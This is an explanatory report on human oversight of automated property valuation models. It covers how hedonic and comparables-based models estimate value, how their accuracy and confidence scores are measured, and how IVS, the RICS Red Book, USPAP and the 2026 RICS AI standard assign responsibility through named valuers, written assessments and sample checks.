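# Human Oversight of Automated Property Valuation: Named Responsibility, Written Assessments and Checking by Sample

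## How automated valuation models work and how their output can be checked

An automated valuation model (AVM) is a computer system that uses mathematical modelling to estimate the value of a specified property at a specified date, without a visit. Mortgage lenders use AVMs to decide how much to lend on a home and to keep track of the homes that already secure their loans. Tax authorities use them to set property tax bills. They are also used by valuers, who are people qualified to give an opinion of value (called appraisers in the US and often surveyors in Britain).

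When a valuer inspects a house and signs a report, it is fairly clear who is responsible for the figure, but a model's figure has no signature unless somebody adds one. Human oversight of automated valuation therefore involves deciding who answers for the reliability of the figures, what that person or body has to write down, and whether somebody must look at every figure or may look at a random sample and judge the rest from it.

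Automated valuation models (AVMs) are widely used in Europe. The European AVM Alliance, an association of AVM vendors, wrote the *Joint Paper on the Use of Automated Valuation Models in Europe* (2025) with a federation of mortgage lenders. Banks used AVMs in 14 of the 16 countries the paper covers, all but Montenegro and Ukraine, and ten countries reported increased use in recent years. Only eight countries require a property inspection for a new mortgage.

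### One house, two methods

These models normally estimate market value. The European AVM Alliance's *European Standards for Statistical Valuation Methods for Residential Properties* (2022) take their definition from European banking law, which defines market value as roughly the amount for which a property should change hands between a willing buyer and a willing seller, after proper marketing and with neither under pressure. Nobody can observe that amount directly, which makes the estimates harder to check.

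There are two main kinds of AVM. A hedonic model treats a house as a bundle of characteristics, each of which adds or subtracts a measurable amount. The idea goes back to 1939, according to *Retrieval-Enhanced Real Estate Appraisal* (2026). The modeller takes past sales in an area and works out which amounts best reproduce the prices. Suppose that for one postcode district the result is this (all the numbers are invented):

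value = 70,000 + 2,400 × floor area in m² − 500 × age in years + 10,000 if there is a garage

For a 40-year-old terraced house of 100 m² with a garage, the equation gives 70,000 + 240,000 − 20,000 + 10,000 = 300,000. It gives the same value for every other house in the district with those characteristics, whether the house faces the park or the ring road.

A comparables-based model starts from the individual house. It searches a database for recent sales of similar homes nearby, adjusts each price for the differences, and combines the results. Say it finds three:

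- A house on the same street, 5 m² smaller, sold last month for 283,000. Adding 12,000 for the missing floor area makes 295,000.
- A house two streets away, the same size but without a garage, sold for 276,000. Adding 10,000 makes 286,000.
- A house 10 m² larger sold a year ago for 300,000. Prices have risen 4% since, which makes 312,000, and taking off 24,000 for the extra space leaves 288,000.

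If the model puts half the weight on the closest match and a quarter on each of the others, the estimate is 291,000. The 9,000 difference between the two estimates could come from something about those streets that the district equation leaves out. Traffic noise, for example, affects neighbours' sale prices even if no database records it.

The European AVM Alliance ranks the second kind well above the first, and holds that only comparables-based models meet European bank guidance on "advanced statistical models". Its members sell AVMs, so they have a commercial interest in this ranking. Whichever kind a model is, somebody still has to compare its estimates with a benchmark to find out how accurate it is.

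### Measuring the error

That something is the benchmark value, usually a sale price and sometimes a surveyor's valuation. The percentage error is the estimate minus the benchmark, divided by the benchmark. If the house above sells for 280,000, the hedonic estimate was about 7% too high and the comparables estimate about 4% too high. Here is that house among six (again invented) for which a lender asked a hedonic model for a figure:

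| House | Estimate | Sale price | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220,000 | 250,000 | −12% |
| 2 | 291,000 | 300,000 | −3% |
| 3 | 204,000 | 200,000 | +2% |
| 4 (the house above) | 300,000 | 280,000 | +7% |
| 5 | 204,000 | 150,000 | +36% |
| 6 | none returned | 230,000 | n/a |

The median absolute error is the middle value when the errors are put in order without their plus and minus signs (2, 3, 7, 12, 36), so here it is 7%. It doesn't reflect the size of the largest errors, and would still be 7% if the estimate for house 5 were ten times too high. The mean absolute error, or plain average, is 12% because the 36% error pulls it up. Three of the five estimates, or 60%, are within 10% of the benchmark. The hit rate, which is the share of valid requests for which the model returned a figure, is five out of six, or 83%.

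These measures have to be read together. If the vendor sets the model to return nothing for houses like number 5, the share within 10% rises to 75% and the median absolute error drops to 5%, but the hit rate falls to 67% and the model is no better at valuing houses. Refusing hard cases may be sensible, but a lender who compares two vendors on accuracy alone could choose the one that refuses more often.

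The direction of the errors matters as well as their size. A model that values half its houses 10% too high and the other half 10% too low has no overall bias, even though every valuation is wrong. A model that values every house 5% too high has a smaller typical error but is biased upward, so a lender who relies on it will lend too much on every house.

The benchmark used to test a model can also be inaccurate. The price in a forced sale or a sale between relatives is a poor guide to market value, and even in an ordinary sale a different buyer might have paid slightly more or less. The European AVM Alliance explains that testers therefore most often quote the share of estimates within 20% of the benchmark, which allows a 10% margin for the model and another 10% for the benchmark.

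A fair test also has to be blind, meaning that the model has no access to the benchmark values. In what the alliance calls a lender test, the lender picks the properties and withholds their benchmark values until the vendor has delivered its estimates. This test is hard to cheat on, but the samples tend to be small. In a bulk test, the vendor draws a very large sample from its own database, and the lender has to trust that the vendor kept the benchmark values out of the calculation.

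Consumer estimates show how much difference extra information makes. Zillow's *What is a Zestimate?* describes the free estimates that this American property website publishes for more than 110 million homes. *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?*, by the estate agent Firks, reports that Zillow's figures of August 2026 put the median error at 1.78% for homes on the market and 7.20% for homes that are not. For a listed home, the model uses the asking price, among other data, and the asking price is a strong indication of the sale price. The 7.20% figure is the relevant one for refinancing, because a homeowner who wants to refinance has not listed the house.

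### Confidence scores and the forecast standard deviation

The measures so far describe a model's past performance over many houses, but a lender deciding on one loan wants to know how far off the estimate for that house might be. Many AVMs therefore return a confidence score with each estimate, usually expressed as a forecast standard deviation (FSD), which is the expected spread of the percentage errors for estimates of that kind.

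Suppose the model returns 300,000 with an FSD of 10%, or 30,000. About 68% of sale prices should fall within one FSD of the estimate, according to a paper from the American mortgage buyer Freddie Mac, so there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the house is worth between 270,000 and 330,000. The chance that it is worth within two FSDs of the estimate, between 240,000 and 360,000, is about 96% on the European AVM Alliance's figures. There is nearly one chance in six that the house is worth less than 270,000, and about one in fifty that it is worth less than 240,000. These figures assume that the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero. If a model produces more very large errors than a bell curve would, the 96% figure for the wider range is too high.

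Vendors have reported confidence in their estimates in incompatible ways. *MISMO Launches Confidence Score Standard for AVMs* (Dohnert, 2025) describes how three vendors might give the same property a "92", a "B" and a "High". MISMO, which sets data standards for the American mortgage industry, introduced a common confidence score, defined as the probability that the estimate lies within 10% of market value. A score of 85% means an 85% chance that it does, as *Turning Confidence into Clarity* (Chrisman Commentary, 2026) explains. The standard reached its final status in April 2026, when MISMO (2026) credited six organisations with putting it into use.

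If errors follow a bell curve, an FSD of 10% gives a common score of 68%, and an FSD of about 7% gives 85%. The vendor HouseCanary instead calculates its confidence score by subtracting the FSD from one. The same 10% FSD then appears as 90, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for a 90% chance that the valuation is right.

A confidence score is a prediction, so it needs its own test. The tester gathers all the estimates with a score of around 85%, waits for the properties to sell, and counts how many estimates were within 10% of the sale price. If only 70% were, the scores are too high, even if the estimates look good on average.

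### What the data leave out

Automated valuation models (AVMs) work from records, which contain little information about a building's condition. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), a London-based professional body, notes that AVMs typically do not account for condition or unusual features at scale. They are more reliable for standard homes that resemble their neighbours. Some assume average condition, while others accept a condition rating as an input, so their estimates depend on the person who entered it. Zillow tells owners that its estimates leave out unreported additions and remodelling. Firks adds that models miss the layout, the quality of a renovation and what lies behind the garden fence.

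The confidence score does not reflect defects that are missing from the records. If the 100 m² house has an unrecorded rotten roof, the model still returns 300,000 with an FSD of 10%.

Homes are also harder to value automatically where few are sold, because a hedonic equation then rests on few prices and a comparables search has to use more distant or older sales. Hungary lets banks rely on a statistical valuation only for flats, and only in places with at least ten sales in the past year. The European AVM Alliance describes a 2023 exercise in Slovenia in which three firms valued homes for a bank. Their results were very close where the market was active, but the values from the model were much lower in quieter places. Commercial property is harder still, because the records are sparser and the buildings less alike. *LLM-Enhanced Multimodal House Price Prediction using Structured, Textual,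 and Visual Features* (2026) cites research on American commercial buildings in which machine learning estimates were closer to sale prices than hedonic estimates, though the improvement was smaller than it is for homes.

Data also go out of date. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) followed the tax assessor of Cook County, Illinois, as the office replaced simple regressions with a machine-learning model and more detailed location data. In Chicago in 2021, mean absolute error fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. In the northern suburbs, where the old values were already fairly good, it fell only from 17.1% to 15.9%. The southern suburbs got the new model in 2023, just as a long price boom stalled in the neighbourhoods where prices had been rising fastest. The new values there were too high, and accuracy did not improve. A good test result from one place and year is therefore weak evidence of how a model will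 perform in another.

### Four ways to oversee a model

**A valuer uses the model's estimate as one of several kinds of evidence** when forming an opinion, perhaps after an inspection. The client receives the valuer's own figure.

**A valuer approves each model figure.** In case-by-case review, which Dutch banks require, a qualified person accepts or rejects the model's value before anyone relies on it. This is often a desktop valuation, done without visiting the property. The valuer may know that the street floods, or notice that the model used a poor comparable, but is little more likely than the model to find a rotten roof.

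**The lender or another body checks the output by sample.** Most figures are used without being checked. In sampling-based assurance, the checker compares a selection of figures with sale prices or fresh valuations and draws a conclusion about all of them. This can show that a model's figures run 5% too high, but it does very little to catch an error in the figure for an individual house outside the sample. If 200 figures in 10,000 are badly wrong, a random check of 100 will on average find two of them.

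Where nobody routinely checks a model's output, errors come to light when an owner complains or a sale goes badly. Slovenian banks come close to this arrangement when they use a model to control property values, since no valuer verifies the result.

In practice, lenders combine these approaches. British lenders accept a model's figure only within limits on the loan-to-value ratio, the confidence score and the type of property. Many Irish lenders send doubtful cases on for a desktop valuation or a visit to the property.

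RICS and the European AVM Alliance, which represents AVM vendors, disagree about which arrangement is good enough. RICS says that AVMs should only support the valuation process, never replace it, in high-risk work, including valuations that inform lending decisions. The Alliance warns that a surveyor or analyst who alters a model's output may introduce a bias that the model did not have. Both sides have a commercial interest, but they also worry about different errors. RICS is mostly concerned about the occasional house that the data misdescribe, and the Alliance about people's tendency to push figures in a convenient direction. A model can be less prone than valuers to that bias and still be worse at valuing houses that the data misdescribe.

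### Three meanings of "accountable"

Suppose a bank takes the 300,000 estimate and lends 270,000. The borrower stops paying, the roof turns out to be rotten, and the house sells for 240,000. The bank has lost 30,000 before costs. People who argue about who is accountable for the loss often mean different things by "accountable".

Valuers who belong to a professional body such as RICS, or who hold a state licence in the United States, can be disciplined with a reprimand or the loss of the right to practise. This discipline applies only to people and firms that have been admitted or licensed, so it covers an automated figure only if a valuer has taken responsibility for the figure or for the decision to rely on it.

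Another is legal liability, which lets whoever suffered the loss sue. To win, the claimant generally has to show more than a wrong figure, such as carelessness or a broken contract. That can be difficult with a model, because an FSD of 10% already implies that about one house in fifty will be worth less than 80% of its estimate, and the bank's loss may fall within the error rate the vendor disclosed.

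The last is a regulator's power over an institution. A banking supervisor can refuse to approve a model, as the Danish and Hungarian authorities can, or order a bank to change how it uses one. The supervisor considers whether the bank's valuations are reliable as a whole and whether the bank has tested them properly, but it does not compensate people for errors in individual valuations.

Who can be held responsible for a valuation changes once valuers stop approving individual figures. Under case-by-case review, the valuer who accepted the 300,000 could face a disciplinary complaint and a lawsuit, and the bank would still answer to its supervisor. If the bank checks by sample and this house was not in it, no valuer has given an opinion on the house. The bank still answers to its supervisor for the quality of its testing, but any claim over the 30,000 would have to be against the vendor, under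 whatever terms the bank and the vendor agreed.

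## Valuation standards under which a model's output needs a valuer's judgement

Valuation standards define a model's output as a valuation only once a valuer has applied judgement to it. From then on, a person is responsible for the figure.

Under the International Valuation Standards (IVS), no model, "for example an automated valuation model (AVM)", can produce a compliant valuation without a valuer applying professional judgement. This rule is in IVS 105, and the edition in force since 31 January 2025 was the first to include a separate standard on models. The International Valuation Standards Council (IVSC) writes the standards for valuers of everything from houses to company shares.

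"Model" here covers anything quantitative that turns inputs into outputs "used in the development of a value", so both a valuer's own spreadsheet and a vendor's AVM are models. On this definition, the output is a step towards the value, and the valuer still has to develop the value from it.

The IVSC's *IVS Exposure Draft Basis for Conclusions* (2026) describes use of the standards as "entirely voluntary", and the IVSC does not monitor how valuers apply them. The standards bind a valuer only where a public authority, a professional body or a contract with the client requires their use. IVS 105 prevents anyone from presenting an unchecked estimate of 300,000 as an IVS-compliant valuation, but it does not stop a bank from lending 270,000 against that estimate. Banking law determines whether the bank may do so.

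The professional body RICS makes the IVS binding on its members by adopting them in its own valuation standards, known as the Red Book, and adds further requirements.

### From a model's figure to a written valuation

PS 1, the Red Book's opening professional standard, is mandatory for every member who gives a written valuation. In paragraph 1.3, RICS repeats the IVS sentence but adds to AVMs valuation software, automated templates, and any model or process that artificial intelligence has assisted or produced. When a valuation rests wholly or partly on the output of such a tool, RICS regards it as a written valuation only if a valuer has applied additional professional judgement, in line with the Red Book's mandatory requirements. The word "additional" suggests that the care a vendor's statisticians put into the model does not meet this requirement.

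RICS (2024) explains that the wording is so insistent because respondents to that summer's consultation on the draft changes wanted more clarity, particularly about AVMs.

Suppose a lender asks a chartered surveyor for a valuation of the 100 m² terraced house, using the model's 300,000 and without a visit. Under the Red Book the job runs roughly like this:

1. The surveyor and the lender agree written terms. RICS treats this as a restricted service, in the same family as a "drive-by" valuation. The terms name the responsible valuer, record that nobody will inspect the house, and list the assumptions that follow, such as a sound roof. The surveyor also has to warn the lender that the report will mention these restrictions and their effect on accuracy.
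2. The surveyor decides whether the model suits the job. This duty sits in VPS 5, the Red Book's short standard on valuation models, which applies to any complex or proprietary model. RICS adds that a more advanced model generally calls for more vigilance against internal errors. A model with a good record on suburban terraces may be useless for a converted chapel.
3. The surveyor takes reasonable steps to verify the information behind the figure. If the model has the house at 100 m² and an old sales brochure gives 88 m², somebody has to sort that out.
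4. The surveyor considers the 300,000 in the light of all this, and accepts it or changes it.
5. The surveyor writes down the key inputs, calculations and analyses, and signs a report that explains the reasoning and mentions any complex or proprietary model.

If the surveyor concludes that no valuation is possible on these terms, the surveyor must turn the work down.

RICS does not set a minimum amount of judgement, such as a number of comparable sales to examine or a time to spend. A surveyor who spends two minutes on each figure and one who spends an hour can both claim to have applied judgement, and the difference will show mainly in their files. Those files should normally cover the valuer's use of judgement, the data considered and the quality checks. A file containing only the model's printout and a signature would be poor evidence of judgement.

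It is also unclear how the rule applies to a large batch. Suppose a lender sends 10,000 model figures to a surveyor, who examines 100 closely and finds them good. The test in paragraph 1.3 is whether a valuer has applied judgement to the output. Read literally, that gives the lender 100 written valuations and 9,900 figures that are still just model output, however reassuring the sample was. This reading seems better than the alternative one could argue for, that the surveyor has exercised judgement about the whole batch. A written valuation is an opinion of what a particular asset is worth, and the surveyor has no such opinion about the houses outside the sample.

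### Accepting a figure, changing it, and answering for it

The Red Book warns valuers to be aware of the implications of "either accepting or manually modifying an AVM output". RICS's *AI or Automated Valuation Model* (2025), a short note for members, repeats the warning. Neither text states the implications, but they follow from the surrounding rules.

A surveyor who cuts the model's figure from 300,000 to 285,000 because the street floods has formed an opinion, and so has one who considers the 300,000 and keeps it, because keeping it means judging that the house is worth that much. Either way the result is a written valuation, and every written valuation needs a named person who accepts responsibility for it. Where a valuation includes input from other valuers, or a separate report on one aspect, RICS still holds the named valuer responsible for the whole. It would be odd if a software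 vendor's contribution gave the valuer more protection than a colleague's.

Changing the model's figure also carries a risk. The European AVM Alliance worries that people push model outputs in a convenient direction, and that could happen here because the lender may want the loan to go ahead. A surveyor who raises an estimate from 300,000 to 320,000 without recording a reason will have trouble showing that the evidence supported the increase.

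PS 1 applies to anyone "undertaking or supervising valuation services". RICS interprets this broadly to include any person who is responsible, or accepts responsibility, for analysing and communicating a written opinion of value. That can include an assistant who runs the model and drafts the report but never signs it, or a director who did none of the drafting but signs as a supervisor or to provide assurance. "Written" covers any electronic form, so a number sent through a lender's portal counts.

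Several people may owe duties under the Red Book for one valuation, but one of them has to be the responsible valuer. PS 2, the Red Book's standard on ethics and competence, requires a named and suitably qualified individual to prepare or supervise the valuation. A supervisor must ensure that the work meets the same minimum standards as if they had done it alone. RICS is stricter here than the IVSC, whose standards allow a firm to be the valuer. Under the Red Book, an individual can sign "for and on behalf of" a firm, but the firm itself cannot be the valuer.

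A firm that RICS regulates must also ensure that all its valuations and processes comply, including valuations for which no RICS member is responsible. It therefore could not avoid the judgement rule by giving AVM work to staff who are not RICS members.

RICS takes its standards into account in disciplinary cases and expects that courts probably will too. If the house sells for 240,000, the lender could argue that the surveyor was at fault for ignoring the flooding or for using a model that nobody had tested on such houses. It would be much harder for the lender to make a case over the rotten roof if the agreed terms assumed a sound one. The borrower may have no claim, because RICS advises valuers to exclude reliance by third parties unless they have agreed to it.

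Members can't avoid these requirements by calling the figure informal. RICS relaxes its technical standards, VPS 1 to 6, for some work, including advice purely for a client's internal use where the contract excludes the valuer's liability. PS 1 and PS 2 still apply, and so does the judgement rule. The RICS Property Journal explains that RICS dropped the idea of "exempted" valuations because nobody can be exempt from professional responsibility for stating an opinion of value. Contracts can still limit what a client recovers. RICS suggests capping liability at a sensible amount, because in some countries, including Britain, an unreasonable attempt to exclude it completely could leave the valuer with unlimited liability.

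### The draft for 2028

On 30 January 2026 the IVSC published a draft of the next edition of its standards and took comments until 30 April. According to the IVSC's *IVS Exposure Draft Published for Consultation*, the final text is due in January 2027 and takes effect in January 2028, so the wording below could still change.

The draft drops the definition of an AVM from the glossary. The IVSC's Standards Review Board thought the term was outdated because "automated valuation systems" had replaced most AVMs and attention had moved to artificial intelligence. It also saw no need to single out AVMs, since IVS 105 covers every model. The second reason is stronger, because vendors and lenders in Europe still use the term, including in the title of their joint 2025 paper.

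The IVSC's *IVS (effective 31 January 2028) Exposure Draft Red Line* (2026) moves the judgement rule from the preamble of IVS 105 into a numbered paragraph and removes the reference to AVMs. Under the draft, no valuation model can produce a compliant valuation without the valuer's professional judgement "and professional scepticism". The rule already covered all models, since the old sentence mentioned AVMs only as an example and the Board remarked that the rule applied generally. The draft adds scepticism, which it defines as a questioning mind and a critical assessment of the analysis throughout the valuation. This gives critics a further ground for faulting a valuer who accepts a model's figure without scrutiny.

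The Board also rewrote its definition of professional judgement, which is now the use of "the valuer's" accumulated knowledge, experience and critical reasoning to make an informed decision. It did so to make clear that "at this point in time" artificial intelligence cannot exercise judgement or scepticism without a valuer's input.

The most direct change concerns tools with opaque logic, meaning that a valuer cannot readily explain or verify how the tool reached its result. If a model uses such a tool, the valuer "remains ultimately responsible for IVS Compliance". Several duties come with this:

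- The valuer must tell the client in the scope of work, before starting, about any significant planned use of opaque tools.
- The model must go through quality controls.
- The valuer's file must cover any significant use of artificial intelligence or similar technology, along with the controls on it.
- The report must disclose the significant use as well.

The Board explains that valuers now use artificial intelligence for data, market research, modelling and report writing, and to help them choose their data and models. Valuers already had to apply judgement to those choices, and the Board wanted clients to be able to see where technology had influenced those decisions.

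A new standard, IVS 107, covers quality controls. The IVSC's examples include arithmetic and logic checks and reviews of the model, inputs and assumptions. The controls may be manual, automated or both, but they must always include judgement and scepticism. They must also include some review and challenge, and become more extensive as the risk of a bad valuation rises. The IVSC's *Quality control becomes explicit* presents the change as making visible what firms already do under their own procedures.

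Under IVS 107, the valuer must complete the quality controls before issuing the report. The IVSC treats an analysis done after the report is issued as a valuation review rather than as quality control. A lender who checks by sample, comparing 100 of last month's valuations with sale prices, may learn a lot about the model, but the comparison could not serve as the quality control for any of those 100 valuations. At most, it could inform the controls on next month's work.

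### What RICS made of the draft

RICS's *Consultation Response International Valuation Standards* (2026) broadly agreed with the new rules on technology and urged the IVSC to reinforce the principle that technology is a tool and will never replace the valuer's judgement. It also said that a valuer who uses an automated model should have to demonstrate that the method suited the asset, that the inputs reflected the assumptions of people in the market, and that the valuer analysed the outputs thoroughly before relying on them. These proposed requirements explain more concretely than PS 1 what judgement on a model involves.

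RICS's reservations were mostly practical. It wanted a clear definition of "significant use", because without one, some valuers will disclose every automated lookup while others disclose nothing. It saw no reason to report the use of artificial intelligence for what amounts to word processing.

RICS was less supportive of IVS 107. It accepted that valuers should check and challenge their work before issuing it, but thought that detailed quality systems for firms were a matter for professional bodies and regulators. It argued that most large firms already have such systems, while small firms and sole practitioners would struggle with formal independent review. RICS is partly defending its own position, because it is one of the regulators whose role it wants the IVSC to respect. But its point about small firms is fair, because a surveyor who works alone has no colleague to challenge a figure.

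The sharpest disagreement was about ranges. Under the draft, valuers would state in the scope of work whether the value will be a single figure, a range, or a single figure within a range. RICS objected strongly, quoting members who feared confusion, disputes and negligence claims. It proposed that a valuer who gives a range should still be required to report one concluded value, except in exceptional circumstances. The Board had made clear that ranges would not be compulsory, so part of the objection is to a requirement that is not in the draft.

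The dispute also affects AVMs, though neither side dwells on this. If a model returns 300,000 with a forecast standard deviation of 10% and the valuer reports only 300,000, the client could learn less about the uncertainty than the model's raw output showed. RICS accepts text about uncertainty alongside a single figure, and the Red Book already requires a comment where the uncertainty is material. The valuer could easily provide some of that text by passing on the model's error estimate, although a valuer who has corrected the inputs may have good reason to think the estimate no longer applies.

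### The American standards

In the United States, appraisers follow the Uniform Standards of Professional Appraisal Practice (USPAP), written by the Appraisal Standards Board of the Appraisal Foundation, a private body. Unlike the IVS, USPAP is backed by law. Appraisals for federally related transactions must conform to it, and California also makes it the minimum standard of conduct for the appraisers it licenses (California Bureau of Real Estate Appraisers, 2026). An appraiser who breaks the rules can therefore face action by the state as well as by a client.

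USPAP makes the appraiser responsible by requiring them to sign a certification, much as the Red Book requires the responsible valuer's signature. It also forbids substantial errors that significantly affect an appraisal. Working RE's *AI Usage in Appraisals*, an article in an American trade magazine, applies this rule to appraisers who copy polished output from artificial intelligence without checking it. The rule does not distinguish between mistakes made by the appraiser and those made by software.

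The Board issues advisory opinions on how USPAP applies to particular situations. Advisory Opinion 18 dealt with the use of an AVM, and Advisory Opinion 37 with computer-assisted valuation tools more generally. According to the Board's notice, reproduced in Working RE, these opinions illustrate and advise but do not establish new standards. An appraiser who misuses an AVM therefore violates USPAP itself rather than an advisory opinion.

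The Board then began drafting a single opinion on technology, Advisory Opinion 41. According to TALCB, the Texas licensing board for appraisers, the first draft covered artificial intelligence, machine learning, regression software and AVMs, and was open for comment until 2 February 2026. A meeting agenda of the Nebraska Real Property Appraiser Board (2026) lists a second draft dated 12 March.

Hogan (2026), in *Why Advisory Opinion 41 Matters to Real Estate Appraisers*, reports that the Board has since adopted the opinion and retired Advisory Opinions 18 and 37. Hogan is chief appraiser at Valligent, a company that sells valuation services, and he presents the opinion as a validation of its approach, so his summary should carry less weight than the text itself.

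He says the opinion treats the output of AVMs and artificial intelligence as an input to the appraiser's work, never as the conclusion. A tool cannot comply with USPAP, so compliance always rests with the appraiser. The appraiser must evaluate the output and follow the confidentiality rules when entering a client's data into someone else's system. This is close to the Red Book's position, and the two bodies seem to have reached their positions independently.

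The American Society of Appraisers (2026) also holds that an appraiser who directly relies on artificial intelligence for research or analysis should disclose this in the relevant section of the report. It doesn't ask appraisers to declare every use, since almost any internet search now involves some artificial intelligence.

### Answering for a model that nobody can inspect

All these standards make a valuer responsible for a figure that the valuer may be unable to explain. A vendor's model might combine hundreds of variables, and the vendor may keep the details secret. Is it reasonable to hold the valuer responsible for such a model's output?

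In the 2028 draft, two paragraphs of IVS 105 appear to conflict. One states that the valuer "must understand the way the valuation model operates". The other accepts that valuers will use models whose reasoning they can't readily explain or verify. If understanding a model means being able to trace how it got from the floor area and postcode to a value of 300,000, no valuer could comply while using an opaque model, and the paragraph accepting such models would never apply.

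The two paragraphs are consistent only if "understand" means something less than being able to explain each valuation. A surveyor can know what data a model uses, roughly what kind of method it is, which houses it values badly and how it has performed in tests, without being able to say why it valued a particular house at 300,000. Hogan describes the American requirement similarly, saying that appraisers need not be software engineers but must understand a tool's method well enough to know whether its results are credible.

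IVS 105 partly supports this milder reading. It lists transparency among the characteristics of an appropriate model, along with accuracy, completeness and timeliness. A model is transparent if everyone who prepares or relies on it understands how it works and its limits. The next paragraph says that a model may lack some of these characteristics, and leaves the valuer to decide whether it is still appropriate. So a valuer can use a model that isn't fully transparent, but has to be able to defend the choice.

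The standards mostly rely on testing in place of inspection. Under the draft, the valuer must test a model to make sure its output is appropriate, analyse the outputs for accuracy and keep monitoring a model that stays in use. If the model comes from outside, the valuer must also assess and document the supplier's capabilities. None of this requires seeing how the model works, since a valuer can compare a secret model's estimates with sale prices as easily as an open one's.

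Tests of this kind measure a model's accuracy across groups of houses. If 340 of 400 estimates for terraced houses in the district were within 10% of the sale price, the surveyor has a decent reason to use the model there, but still doesn't know whether the estimate of 300,000 is that close or is out by more than 10%, as the other 60 were.

To judge a model's output, the surveyor needs evidence about the house itself. Suppose three recent sales nearby point to about 260,000 and the model gives a different figure. If the model lists the comparable sales it used, the surveyor might find that it relied on a house with a loft conversion. If the model is opaque, the surveyor can't check this and has to trust the model, trust the three sales or investigate further. By then the surveyor has done a large part of an ordinary desktop valuation. The less valuers can see of a model's reasoning, the more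 independent evidence they need, which reduces the saving that made the model attractive.

A defender of the rule could reply, with some justification, that valuers have always relied on things they cannot inspect. Few surveyors could reconstruct a published house price index, and most would accept a structural engineer's report without redoing the calculations. But an engineer can answer questions about the particular building and has a professional reputation at stake. A valuer can't see how an opaque model produced its figure, and the vendor may only be able to repeat the average error rate.

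The responsibility is also limited, because the draft makes the valuer ultimately responsible for complying with the standards, not for guaranteeing the number. A surveyor who chose a suitable model, tested it, looked at local evidence, told the client about the opaque tool and recorded all of this may have complied fully even if the valuation is 15% out. Skipping all of these steps would break the standards, however accurate the valuation. Valuers must therefore answer for their decision to rely on the model, which they can reasonably be expected to do even when they can't answer for its arithmetic.

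If a model has a significant limitation that the valuer cannot justify, the valuation does not comply, and the valuer has to find another method or refuse the job. The draft does not specify how much testing is enough to justify relying on an opaque model. RICS asked the IVSC for more guidance on this, including how to validate automated outputs. RICS's own standard on artificial intelligence, in force since March 2026, is more specific. It requires a written decision on reliability and provides for random dip samples.

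## The RICS standard of 2026: a named surveyor, a written decision and random dip samples

Since 9 March 2026, RICS members and RICS-regulated firms have also had to follow *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), a standard that covers surveying of every kind, including valuation and construction work. Its central rule is that a named surveyor must decide in writing whether an AI output is reliable enough to use. A three-sentence exception allows firms that produce outputs automatically or in large numbers to check random samples instead.

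RICS seems to have written the standard with chatbots in mind more than AVMs. Its spring 2025 consultation on a draft drew 71 respondents. According to RICS's *Response to consultation on the Responsible use of AI professional standard* (2025), 53% of answers to a question about current practice came from people who used only generic tools such as ChatGPT in their surveying services, and 36% from people who used no AI in those services. One respondent asked whether RICS should consult an expert in AI financial modelling or financial services. The working group behind the standard replied that the financial sector's input was not essential to a general, high-level document, which may be why the rule on sampling contains no statistics.

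### Which models the standard covers

Some AVMs fall outside the standard because they are not AI. RICS gives the example of models that apply fixed formulas to structured data. The standard uses the OECD's definition of an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. A machine-learning AVM clearly meets this definition. A hedonic equation is harder to classify, because a computer may have estimated the amount for each property feature from past sales, but the equation then applies those amounts unchanged. A firm that decides its AVM is not AI must still comply with the Red Book, whose judgement rule covers every AVM.

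An output must also have a "material impact" on the surveying service. Pullinger and Rowlands ask whether the output can influence the service and, if so, what sort of influence it has. Their examples include a summary of documents that a surveyor relies on in a report, and a recommendation about which part of a building to inspect for a fault. When a firm passes an AVM figure straight to a lender, the figure is the service, so it easily meets the test.

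It is less clear whether a model's figure has a material impact when a valuer uses it only as a cross-check, after reaching an opinion. If a very different figure would make the valuer reconsider, the model can influence the valuation, so it is safer to treat its use as material. The firm must record a finding of material impact and the reasons for it, but need not record uses of AI that have no such impact. RICS made this concession after respondents complained about paperwork.

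Most of the other duties fall on the firm. Three of them bear on reliability, and each has a gap that matters for AVMs.

The register of systems lists each AI system with a material impact, its purpose, the date of first use and the date of the next review. It does not have to show which version of the model the firm is using. RICS listed version control among its additions after the consultation, but the published standard does not require it. Vendors retrain AVMs as new sales come in, so good results from a March sample may be poor evidence about the model the firm runs in June.

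**Supplier due diligence** means sending written questions to the vendor before buying. The firm must ask about the accuracy, relevance and diversity of the training data, any known gaps, and the extent of the vendor's liability. It does not have to ask how accurate the model's estimates are. It must record how far anyone has tested the system for fitness for purpose, but a record showing very little testing would meet this requirement. If the vendor refuses to answer, the firm can still go ahead, provided it enters the risks of the missing information in its risk register.

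**The risk register** must cover risks including erroneous outputs and bias. For each risk, the firm states the likelihood, the likely impact, its plan to manage the risk and how much risk it is willing to accept. Staff responsible for decisions about AI must update the register at least quarterly. Some respondents preferred reviews tailored to each tool, perhaps twice a year, but the working group thought AI was developing too fast for that. The group also rejected compulsory external audits as too costly, though it noted some firms already commission them.

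### What the surveyor has to write down

Members and firms must use professional judgement to decide whether each output with a material impact is reliable, and must document the decision. RICS lists five things the document must contain. The right-hand column shows what a surveyor might write about the model's figure of 300,000 for the 100 m² terraced house.

| Required content | Possible entry |
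|---|---|
| Any relevant assumptions | The roof is sound and the condition is average for the street. |
| Key concerns about reliability, including the reliability of the underlying data | The floor area may be wrong. |
| The reason for each concern | The model uses 100 m², but an old sales brochure gives 88 m². |
| Whether anything could lessen each concern | A floor plan from the owner would settle it. The lender needs an answer today. |
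| The effect on overall reliability, and a conclusion on whether the output can reasonably be used for its intended purpose | At 88 m² the estimate would be about 29,000 lower. The figure is good enough for a loan of 120,000, but not for one of 270,000. |

The last entry depends on the purpose. The same doubtful figure can be acceptable for a small loan but not for a large one, and the surveyor does not certify that 300,000 is right.

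Several respondents commented on this part of the draft, and one suggestion was that the decision should take account of uncertainty ranges and the model's variability. RICS declined, saying there was no settled view of which ranges are acceptable. That reason is fair for a chatbot that summarises leases, since there is no agreed way to measure its error, but it is weak for AVMs. Many AVMs return a forecast standard deviation (FSD) with each estimate, which a firm can test against later sales. A surveyor can discuss the FSD under "concerns", and a decision about an AVM figure that ignored it would leave out the most useful number available.

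Another suggestion was that firms could attach a clear disclaimer to AI-generated content. The working group called disclaimers "wholly inappropriate" here, because every client should get the benefit of human judgement, including those who would have accepted a disclaimer.

If the surveyor concludes that the output cannot reasonably be used, the firm must tell the client in writing and give its reasoning or a summary of it. The firm can keep a favourable decision on file, but RICS tells clients they are entitled to ask for it.

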